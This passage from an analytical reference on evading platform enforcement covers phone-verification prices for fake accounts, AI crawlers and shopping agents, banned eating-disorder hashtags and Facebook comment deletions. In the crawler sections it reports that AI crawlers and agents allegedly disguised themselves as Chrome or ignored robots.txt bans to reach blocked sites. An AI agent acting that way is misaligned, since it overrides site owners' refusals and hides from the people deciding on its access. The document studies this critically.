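The price of accounts fell when a cheap source of phone numbers opened and recovered when Google closed it. This is better evidence that the source affected the price than a fall or a rise alone would be, but Thomas and colleagues claim only a correlation. Google changed several rules at once, and the researchers suspected that cheap numbers from India and Indonesia, where people seemed to be verifying accounts by hand, had also helped lower the price. Merchants who charged more than $150 per thousand accounts never changed their prices much, so the changes were mostly among cheaper merchants.

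The price also rose only to its earlier level. Google had restored the old barrier without raising it. In April Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts to see what merchants were doing. The share of phone numbers supplied by Bandwidth.com, the carrier behind most of the internet numbers, had fallen from 80 per cent to 12 per cent. Merchants had found some internet phone services that were new to Google, and were using each number as many times as the rules allowed.

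Google could not block every carrier that merchants used without shutting out legitimate users. Of the accounts verified through Bandwidth.com, 41 per cent were legitimate, but for the next seven most abused carriers the share was between 91 and 99 per cent. Merchants who moved from internet numbers to ordinary mobile carriers were therefore harder to stop.

Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* describes later services that pass on only the single code a customer needs to register, without selling accounts or renting out numbers. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* reports that at least one of these services ran on thousands of infected Android phones. Like the infected home computers in the 3ve advertising fraud, these phones have real owners and ordinary connections.

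### Prices in 2024 and 2025

Anybody can now follow this market from day to day. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, introduced an index of what sellers charge to receive one verification text, covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. These are some of the average prices that University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives for the year to July 2025:

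| Country of the number | Price | Platform | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

In 2013, the Twitter study found phone verification advertised at 10 to 15 cents in bulk and 25 cents in smaller orders. Twelve years later, American and British numbers cost about the same, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, since the older figures come from a few advertisements that may have covered other countries. But it gives no sign that a decade of blocking suspicious numbers has made verification much more expensive.

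The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. These prices give people in those countries limited protection, because operators can often use numbers from elsewhere. Most Facebook users would not notice, for example, that an account posting about an American election was registered with a Russian number. But WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, so an operator who wants to pass as Japanese there has to pay for a Japanese number.

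A low price is also a poor measure of any one platform's defences. The same SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost from the popular ones. A small platform could tighten its limit on accounts per number without changing the price of its fake accounts, because the seller had already paid for the card.

### What else moves the price

Demand can raise prices even when no platform has changed anything. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12 per cent on Telegram and 15 per cent on WhatsApp. The researchers think campaigns were buying local numbers. Someone unaware of the elections might have attributed the rise to better enforcement. Prices can also fall because buyers have lost interest.

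Verifications sold at the same price may also differ greatly in how often they work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent, mainly because the first used virtual numbers and the second used physical SIM cards. If a buyer paid 10 cents for every attempt, a successful registration would cost on average about 48 cents from the first seller and 11 cents from the second.

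Some sellers are also dishonest. Eight of the merchants in the Twitter study tried to sell a total of 3,317 duplicate accounts, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. At least 6 per cent of the accounts the researchers bought also ended up with someone else.

COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the Cambridge index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, so its average can change even if no seller changes a price. With 900 verifications on offer at 10 cents and 100 at 50 cents, the average is 14 cents. If the cheaper seller's stock falls to 100, the average rises to 30 cents. That might reflect a real shortage, but the index relies on the stock that sellers list, and its makers suspect that several of the large sellers they considered were reselling other sellers' numbers.

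These prices don't cover accounts that operators make for themselves. Dek thinks governments often make their own, although some probably buy from the same sellers as everyone else.

### Going after SIM cards

Governments have started to act against the sellers' supply of phone numbers. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. Sellers, including some with offices in Russia, kept selling numbers from other countries, so at least part of the trade was displaced. In April 2025, the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards that receive texts in bulk. In *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, Baldock (2026) reported that the mobile operator was sharing intelligence with the National Crime Agency to locate them.

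In October 2025 police from several European countries seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 active SIM cards from a group whose customers had set up almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. At the prices merchants paid in 2014, those cards would have cost between $5,600 and $16,800. Losing them probably hurt the group much less than losing its two sales websites and the money in its frozen accounts, which held €431,000 and another $333,000 in cryptocurrency. The Cambridge team's published analysis ends three months before the raid, so it can't show whether verification became more expensive afterwards.

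Fake accounts can also get cheaper to make with no change in enforcement. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from HUMAN Security that AI is making it much easier to set up a phone farm for scams. The firm has a commercial interest in such warnings, but checks that a platform leaves unchanged may well get cheaper to pass each year.

Stricter checks are still far more expensive to beat. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a complete synthetic identity, good enough to pass a bank's checks on new customers, starts at $200, about 2,000 times the price of a British text verification. Hardly any spammer could afford that for each of a thousand accounts, but a fraudster who needs one bank account to receive stolen money could. A social media platform that required the same documents would also have to require them from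 all its honest users.

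## Web crawlers: what happened after sites blocked declared AI bots

Web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, often face a much weaker check than sellers of fake accounts, who have to pass a platform's check on every account. Sites often decide whether to let a crawler in based on the name it gives. AI companies run crawlers to collect training text and to look up answers for users. Many sites have refused them since the rise of generative AI around 2022, and there is evidence that some of the refused traffic came back under another name.

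### Robots.txt and the name a crawler gives

Site owners use *robots.txt*, a text file at the top level of a site, to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Its rules can name a particular crawler or use an asterisk to cover all of them. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary, and a crawler can ignore the file or never open it.

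The name comes from the *user-agent string*, a line of text that browsers and crawlers send with their requests. OpenAI's data-collecting crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot. A site can go further than robots.txt and have its server refuse every request that carries a certain name. But the crawler's developer writes the string and can make the crawler look like the Chrome browser by changing one line.

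In the earlier model's terms, the switching cost is close to zero. An operator who accepts a site's refusal gets nothing from the site. If being caught in disguise leads only to another refusal, the operator is better off disguising its crawler whenever that has any chance of working. Blocking crawlers by name therefore hurts honest operators the most.

Many sites now refuse AI crawlers. According to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), 12.7 per cent of the sites it surveyed ban AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, another 27.2 per cent ban all bots, and only 1.8 per cent explicitly welcome AI crawlers. (Zyte sells scraping tools, so it benefits if customers think access is getting harder.)

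### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of websites and sells tools for blocking bots. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine reads web pages to answer questions, of disguising its crawler. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites even though their servers blocked both of its declared crawlers.

*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes a test by Cloudflare. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could easily discover. It banned all bots in the sites' robots.txt files and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content.

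Perplexity first requested pages under its declared name. After the block, Cloudflare saw requests from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million declared requests a day from Perplexity and attributed another 3 to 6 million undeclared ones to it. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests as well, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and relied on other websites.

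In the same test, by contrast, OpenAI's ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban from the file and served a block page instead, ChatGPT stopped again and sent no follow-up requests under other names.

Using unlisted domains was a good idea because hardly anyone else had a reason to visit them. If a page's contents turned up in an answer, Cloudflare could tell without a classifier that something had fetched the page. The estimate of 3 to 6 million requests is much less certain because it covers tens of thousands of real sites, where Cloudflare had to use machine learning and network signals to separate Perplexity's disguised requests from other traffic. Cloudflare also doesn't report testing a domain that left Perplexity unblocked, which would have shown whether the disguised requests came only after a refusal.

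### Is fetching a page for a user crawling?

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers remotely. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, for specialised tasks, and that the millions of other requests were unrelated to Perplexity.

The two companies' counts of undeclared requests differ by a factor of at least 67. By Cloudflare's count, between 11 and 23 per cent of Perplexity's requests were undeclared, compared with about 0.2 per cent by Perplexity's. Cloudflare didn't publish enough of its method for outsiders to determine which is right. But even Perplexity's figure of 45,000 requests a day would be more than enough to produce the answers about the test domains, which Perplexity's reply doesn't mention.

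Perplexity also argued that it wasn't crawling. It said that a crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked about them, while its assistant fetches a page to answer a question a person has just asked, and neither stores the page nor trains on it. Perplexity pointed out that Google also puts its users' requests ahead of robots.txt when it fetches a page on their behalf.

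This is a reasonable argument about what robots.txt should cover. A person who asks an assistant to read a restaurant review is doing something close to reading it in a browser. The publisher may still object, since that person sees none of its advertisements. But the argument only justifies fetching the page openly, under the name Perplexity-User, and the servers in Cloudflare's test had refused that name. It doesn't explain why requests should then arrive under Chrome's name. (If they went through a remote browser, that browser may simply have reported what it was.)

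Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised crawler's characteristics to its blocking rules, including those for free customers. It expected the behaviour to change as soon as it published the post. A later fall in detections of that disguise would therefore be weak evidence that Perplexity had stopped.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is also about a user-agent string. In July 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity, a lawyer for Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as Chrome. According to Amazon's later complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity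 released a version of Comet that got past it.

That is Amazon's account, but such a quick update looks like a response to the barrier. Comet was already using Chrome's name before the barrier went up, so that was not a response to it. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so it may have inherited the string. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, notes that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products, and that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. As with Methbot, a comparison of behaviour before and after enforcement would miss any concealment adopted in advance.

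Amazon wanted Perplexity to label its Comet assistant and to respect whatever Amazon then decided about it. The label would have made Comet easy for Amazon to block. Amazon said it needed to know which visitors were agents to protect customers' data, and that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to stop users from avoiding its ads.

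Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge barred Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) explains the judge's reasoning that a customer's permission did not count as permission from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August.

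According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that the customer is the one who "accesses" Amazon, because Comet runs on the customer's own computer and only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The court treated the assistant as a tool, not a person who could break the law. It said it was not setting general rules for AI agents. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the court also did not rule on tort claims. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's post, adds that under a footnote in the opinion Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

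On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to bar Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, so Perplexity could still lose. For now, the hacking laws have not imposed a significant penalty for leaving an agent unlabelled.

The ruling may also encourage designs that are harder to detect. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their agents use. If a company follows this advice and runs its agent on a customer's computer, the agent also connects from the customer's home IP address, which gives it the same cover that 3ve's operators got from infected computers. The ruling doesn't settle the Cloudflare dispute, because it leaves open what happens when a company's own servers fetch the page.

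Amazon can recognise some agents that don't identify themselves. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The number of agents Amazon fails to recognise is unknown.

### Which declared bots obey

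Both accusations against Perplexity come from companies in dispute with it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, provide broader evidence from Duke University, which was not selling a blocking service. They logged visits to 36 university websites over 40 days, including visits from 130 bots that declared a name. On one busy site they also tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each: the site's usual file, one with an instruction to wait 30 seconds between requests, one that limited most bots to one section, and one that banned most bots entirely.

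Average compliance was 62 per cent with the delay, 31 per cent with the one-section limit and 26 per cent with the ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But the 62 per cent figure somewhat overstates the effect of the delay rule, because many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between requests before it was introduced.

The average also hides very large differences. Under the full ban, a bot that obeyed could request only robots.txt itself:

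| Declared name | Operator | Promised to obey robots.txt? | Compliance with full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |

The result for ChatGPT-User agrees with Cloudflare's test. PerplexityBot was no more compliant under the ban than under the usual robots.txt, although it had largely kept to the one-section limit. Some bots may not have read the ban, since fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week.

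More sites in Zyte's survey ban GPTBot by name than ban any other crawler. Its operator's fame probably explains much of this, but the bans still fall most often on a bot that declares itself and, at least at Duke, obeyed.

An important limitation of the study is that it sorts bots by the names they declare. If an operator obeyed the ban under one bot's name and returned as Chrome, the first bot would still score 100 per cent. The data allow a rough check for one form of this evasion, switching to headless browsers. Scrapers often use these browsers, which run without a visible window and in many cases identify themselves as headless in their user-agent string. Kim and colleagues logged 2,777 requests from them under the delay rule, 4,207 under the one-section limit and 1,282 under the full ban. If banned bots had switched to headless browsers in large numbers, the last figure should have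 been the highest. Bots that used an ordinary Chrome string would not appear in any of these counts.

Kim and colleagues also looked for impostors by checking whether a small share of the requests under a bot's name came from an unusual network. They found signs of impersonation for 18 bots. For Googlebot, which the site had exempted from its bans, 33 of 9,103 requests looked suspicious. The university already filtered out some impostors, so the rate of attempts was probably higher. Blocking GPTBot by name gives its operator a reason to stop using that name, and exempting Googlebot gives other bots a reason to impersonate it.

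### A fourfold rise that needs no change in behaviour

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 per cent. These figures are among the most alarming published, and TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI bots for access.

The bypass rate can rise without any change in how bots behave, because it also goes up when sites ban more pages. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and fetches 1,000 pages a day. If 33 of those pages are off limits, its bypass rate is 3.3 per cent. If site owners then ban another 100 of them, the rate rises to 13.3 per cent, even though the bot has not changed. Sites were becoming much stricter, and TollBit found that the number refusing or redirecting AI bots had grown by 336 per cent in a year. That figure counts refusals by servers, not lines in robots.txt,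 so it only suggests that new bans raised the bypass rate. A better measure of compliance would be the share of requests that went to banned pages, counting only bots that had recently read the ban.

TollBit's later figures don't establish a clear trend either. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, but only for Europe and only for bots that fetch pages on demand.

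All these rates also depend on identifying AI bots. Digiday, reporting on TollBit's data for late 2025, notes that many scrapers look just like human visitors. If the worst offenders disguised themselves well enough, they would drop out of the figures and the measured bypass rate would fall.

### Giving honest bots a verifiable identity

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key the operator has published. ChatGPT's agent was signing its requests this way by August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues.

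Signatures make it much harder to impersonate a welcome bot such as Googlebot, but they don't stop an unsigned crawler that is disguised as Chrome, because human visitors don't sign their requests either. A signature also makes a crawler easier to block, so an operator who expects to be blocked has little reason to adopt one.

That changes if the site offers signed bots something in return, such as access to some pages or access for a fee. If this access is worth $a$ to the operator after any fee, a disguise pays only when

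$$(1-d)v - dL > a$$

where $v$ is what the pages are worth, $d$ is the probability that the site sees through the disguise, and $L$ is the cost of being caught.

Suppose the pages are worth 10 and the site detects half of all disguised crawlers, with no further penalty. Disguise is then worth 5, so an operator would do better to accept honest access worth 6. If the site offers nothing, the penalty $L$ has to exceed 10 to deter disguise. One site can hardly impose such a penalty alone. Cloudflare's removal of Perplexity from its verified list might come closer, because it could lead many sites to treat Perplexity's declared requests differently too.

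Some publishers won't want this bargain because they object to the use of their text, not to crawlers disguising themselves. Others seem to be moving towards it. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that rules explicitly allowing GPTBot tripled in a year, although GPTBot remains the most blocked AI crawler.

There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether verified identity has reduced concealment. A useful experiment would repeat Cloudflare's test on two sets of unlisted domains, one admitting signed bots and the other refusing them, and compare how often disguised requests arrive at each. Counting signed requests wouldn't answer the question, because an operator can sign requests to sites that welcome its bot and disguise those to sites that refuse it.

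## Instagram's banned eating-disorder hashtags

Instagram users write their own hashtags, just as crawler operators write their own user-agent strings. In April 2012 Instagram hid the search results for some hashtags popular with people who promote eating disorders, and many of those people changed the spelling. Georgia Tech, the university behind the best-known study of the ban, claimed in its headline announcing the study that banning words on Instagram "Doesn't Help" and "Makes It Worse". There is good evidence that people switched to other spellings, but much weaker evidence that the ban did more harm than good.

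### Forty spellings for each tag

Pro-eating-disorder communities present anorexia and bulimia as lifestyles, and members encourage each other to keep losing weight. Some also find support there that is hard to get elsewhere. After critical press coverage, Instagram blocked searches for certain tags, put a warning and a link to help over others, and disabled accounts that promoted self-harm. People could still add a blocked tag to a post, but nobody could find the post by searching for it.

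For *Instagram content moderation and lexical variation in Pro-Eating disorder communities* (2016), Chancellor and colleagues collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They looked for "lexical variants", tags almost identical to 17 that Instagram had blocked or put behind a warning. Each of the 17 had about 40 variants on average, and one had 107. Chancellor said that people had "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". The variants also grew more complex over time. If a platform banned "gardening", for example, the first variants might double one letter, while later ones might change several.

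The count probably includes some tags that were not attempts at evasion. Among the 99 variants of "anorexia", BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat* lists the ordinary English adjective and what look like its equivalents in other languages, which people would have used without a ban. Deliberate misspellings are much harder to explain except as evasion. A former member of the community told BuzzFeed News that the misspellings had seemed to appear overnight, and that she could still find the same material just as easily. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with the fall in the banned tags.

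### Did the ban make things worse?

Posts with the variant tags got 30 per cent more likes and 15 per cent more comments than posts with the original ones, and more often dealt with self-harm, isolation and suicide. According to Georgia Tech's announcement, users were "driving up participation and support" by inventing new words. But BuzzFeed News reported that the researchers did not directly attribute the higher engagement to Instagram's policy.

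They were right to be careful, because the same figures could appear if the ban had worked on most people. Suppose 1,000 people each post once under a tag. The 800 casual users get 20 likes each, and the 200 committed users, who have more friends in the community, get 28. The average is 21.6. Instagram then blocks the tag, the casual users stop posting about the subject, and the committed users each post again under a misspelling. The average rises 30 per cent, to 28 likes, although no individual's posts have become more popular and total likes have fallen from 21,600 to 5,600.

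Selection of this kind could also explain the darker content, if the people who cared enough to learn a new spelling were more seriously ill to begin with. Hiding search results doesn't remove anyone, so casual users would have dropped out on their own. The misspellings are substitution, but the differences in likes and subject matter may come entirely from who switched. De Choudhury, one of the researchers, told BuzzFeed News that they couldn't explain why the variant posts focused more on loneliness and self-harm.

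Two other things could have widened the gap in likes. The variants mostly came later, when posts had a much larger potential audience: Instagram grew from 1 million to 15 million users in 2011 alone. The block may also have reduced likes on posts with the original tags, because strangers could no longer find them by searching.

The ban could still have done harm. De Choudhury pointed out that a search had once returned only the intended tag, but now brought up dozens of similar ones Instagram hadn't blocked. A curious teenager might have found more material this way than before. De Choudhury also argued that constantly changing tags made it harder for Instagram to work out who needed help. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't tell from them whether more or fewer people saw the material after April 2012.

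To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same accounts from before the ban. If the people who switched to misspellings had always received more likes and written more about self-harm, selection would explain the difference. If their posts became darker after they switched, the ban or the smaller group it pushed them into might be responsible. Comparing the blocked tags with those that only carried a warning would also help, because tags with a warning stayed searchable and gave people less reason to change the spelling.

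### Posts with no hashtags

Tracking the accounts would have to include their untagged posts, which a hashtag-based collection misses. Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, looked for untagged posts on Instagram and on Tumblr, a blogging site. On Instagram, Gerrard found 96 relevant accounts from their profile text and read 1,612 posts from the 74 that were public. On Tumblr, Gerrard read 20 posts from each of 50 blogs, most of which the site had recommended.

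| | Posts read | Posts with any hashtag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 1,612 | 561 | 35% |
| Tumblr | 1,000 | 218 | 22% |
| Total | 2,612 | 779 | 30% |

A count of tagged posts would therefore have missed at least 70 per cent of this material. Some of the casual users in the example above could have kept posting the same pictures without a tag, and anyone counting hashtags would have mistaken this for deterrence.

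Gerrard thinks people probably left out hashtags because they knew that platforms were watching them. Some clearly expected moderation, since they wrote in their profiles that they weren't promoting anything, or told followers about a back-up account in case they lost the main one. But many people post without hashtags for no particular reason, and there is no count from before 2012 to compare with. Tumblr users also tagged fewer of their posts than Instagram users did, even though Tumblr never blocked the tags and only showed a message offering support. Users of the two sites have different habits, so this doesn't refute Gerrard's explanation, but the missing tags are weaker evidence of evasion than the misspelled ones.

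Gerrard also found that members hardly needed to search, because Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest all began recommending such posts once Gerrard had shown an interest in them. Pinterest sent them by email almost every day. Gerrard concludes that blocking hashtags may protect curious newcomers but does little about people who already belong to the community. If so, much of the ban's benefit would be to people who never joined, whom neither study measured.

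### What happened after Facebook deleted a comment

Better evidence that enforcement can reduce rule-breaking comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers 412 million public comments that adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

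A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they changed a setting. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the author. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are almost the same, so any sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably an effect of the deletion. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

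The threshold didn't fully determine which comments were deleted, because users could report a comment below it and other systems could leave up one above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the difference in later behaviour by the difference in the chance of deletion. Suppose Facebook deletes 20 per cent of comments just below the threshold and 70 per cent of those just above. If people who posted comments just above it later average 0.06 fewer violations than those just below, the estimated effect of one deletion is 0.06 divided by 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

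The results for people who hadn't recently broken the rules were as follows:

| Days after the deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.19 |

Users just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week, so a deletion cut that by about half. Users who had a comment deleted also wrote about a third less that week, which accounts for some of the reduction. Over the full four weeks, they did not write clearly less, but they still broke fewer rules. However, more than half of that four-week reduction came in the first week.

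Deletion also affected other people in the same conversation. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one led to about 0.95 fewer later violations, against a baseline average of 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. Part of the drop occurred because the conversation was shorter. Neither deleting comments in longer threads nor hiding them had a clear effect. Deletion may have been more effective than hiding because it came with a warning, or because hiding was applied to milder comments.

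Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured later rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would count as reformed. This is the study's main weakness for the present question. The researchers checked whether scores bunched just below the threshold, as they would if people reworded comments until they barely passed, and found no sign of it. That makes precise gaming of the threshold unlikely, but someone who switched to a coded phrase might score too low for this check to detect. A rate of rule-breaking based on a random sample of what people view would avoid the problem.

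The effect on other people in the thread is harder to explain as evasion. Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything, so they had no feedback to learn from. They probably behaved better because they never saw the comment that would have provoked them. The study can't completely separate deterrence from substitution among the people whose comments were deleted, but it seems unlikely that people who had just lost their temper in a comment section replaced half of their violations with coded language within a week.

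The estimates also apply only to comments near the threshold, which were borderline by Facebook's standards. They provide little evidence about people who post blatant threats or about organised groups.

### Casual and committed offenders

Facebook commenters might comply, rather than change their spelling as members of an eating-disorder community do, because many ordinary users don't know they are breaking a rule. In a survey described in Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 44 per cent of Instagram respondents who had received a strike (a recorded violation) said they hadn't known the rule. More than 36 per cent said Meta had misunderstood their post. People have an obvious motive to give these answers, but a warning is useful to anyone who is telling the truth.

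The switching condition from the beginning of this reference gives another reason. An angry commenter gains very little from a threat and would have to work out alone how to disguise the next one, so giving up is easier. A member of a close online community could lose friends and support by giving up, and can copy a new tag from somebody else. Thousands can use a misspelling that one person invented, so switching takes each of them almost no effort and $k$ is close to zero. The new tag is useful only if others adopt it too, but it spreads easily in a group whose members already follow each other.

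Similarly, Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) reports that nearly 80 per cent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, while some people were determined to post prohibited content whatever the policy. Meta therefore decided to apply more severe penalties at the seventh strike.

The 80 per cent figure is poor evidence that warnings work. Like the Facebook study, it presumably counts only violations that Meta detected. Most people would also have avoided another violation without a warning. Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 interventions in a week, so at least 77 per cent of them had none, even though their comments had not been automatically deleted. The two figures cover different periods and users, but a low rate of repeat violations is clearly possible without much deterrence.

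Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day. Deletion reduced their later violations by 0.28 over four weeks, compared with 0.19 for first-time offenders, though the estimate for repeat offenders is much less certain. These repeat offenders had only one other recent violation, so most were probably not committed offenders, and the result does little to contradict the idea that committed offenders resist enforcement.

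The two platforms also enforced their rules differently. Instagram blocked specific hashtags, which anyone could identify by searching for them, while Facebook deleted individual comments and warned the people who had posted them. Instagram might have got more compliance if it had warned users, and Facebook might have got more evasion if it had published a list of forbidden phrases. The difference between casual and committed users is a plausible explanation for the contrasting results, but nobody has tested it by applying the same enforcement to both groups.

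*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) gives some support to moderation even in eating-disorder communities. It compared discussions on Twitter, Reddit and TikTok, which moderate the subject differently, and found that those on Reddit and TikTok were more oriented towards recovery than those on Twitter. Moderation may have helped, or people who wanted to promote eating disorders may have moved to Twitter because promoting them was easier there.

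### Blocked searches and recommended videos

People still get around platforms' blocks on search terms. In 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described a test in which a trivial change to a blocked phrase let a teenager's account on Instagram reach content meant to be off limits. In June of that year, after pressure from European regulators, TikTok blocked searches for a popular hashtag that promoted extreme thinness. Little (2026), in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, reports that TikTok's recommendations nevertheless served such videos to a test account run by Media Matters, a campaign group. Because the test used only one account, it doesn't show how often this happens.

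Larger studies suggest that recommendations matter more than searches on TikTok. Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, review an analysis of more than a million videos from the histories of users who donated their data. TikTok showed disproportionately more dieting and pro-eating-disorder videos to people with eating disorders, whether or not they had "liked" such videos. Watch time seems to matter more than likes. Blocking search terms doesn't stop TikTok from recommending these videos, so the number of blocked terms is a poor guide to how much of this content vulnerable people see.

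The videos are also harder to recognise. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes videos whose meaning comes from combining an image, a song and a caption that are each harmless alone. Some communities have also adopted ordinary words as codes. A platform can block a misspelling that nobody else uses, but if an everyday word appears in 1,000 posts and only 20 of them promote eating disorders, blocking it has a precision of 2 per cent. Shaveet and colleagues propose constantly updating a collection of examples labelled by clinicians and by people who know the current codes. They don't measure how common these videos are or whether bans caused the change. People would probably have communicated through images and music on TikTok even without bans, because it is built around video.

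*Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of self-harm communities on TikTok, found coded hashtags, and none of the posts it analysed carried a platform warning. It concludes that the vast majority had bypassed moderation, but it could analyse only posts that were still available. If TikTok had removed nine out of ten such posts, the study could have found the same result in those that remained.

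### Can language models read the code?

Language models can use context, so they may recognise a coded expression that isn't on any list. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network, all published between October 2025 and May 2026. Two people had marked every coded expression they found in the captions and posts. The codes concerned many sensitive subjects, not just eating disorders.

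Each model worked once with only basic instructions and a few examples, and once with a guide to 11 ways of encoding a meaning, such as changing letters, using sound-alikes or substituting emoji. The researchers repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. The table gives the results for individual coded expressions, without the guide and then with it:

| Model | Recall, English | Precision, English | Recall, Chinese |
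|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% → 62% | 79% → 71% | 12% → 36% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 62% → 66% | 75% → 72% | 36% → 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 53% → 59% | 68% → 71% | 9% → 24% |

Even with the guide, the models missed at least a third of the coded expressions in English. They were better at deciding whether a post contained any code, with an accuracy of 83 to 84 per cent. A conventional classifier reached 68 per cent on posts built around keywords it hadn't seen in training. Language models therefore improve on detectors that learn particular words, and newer models may well do better still.

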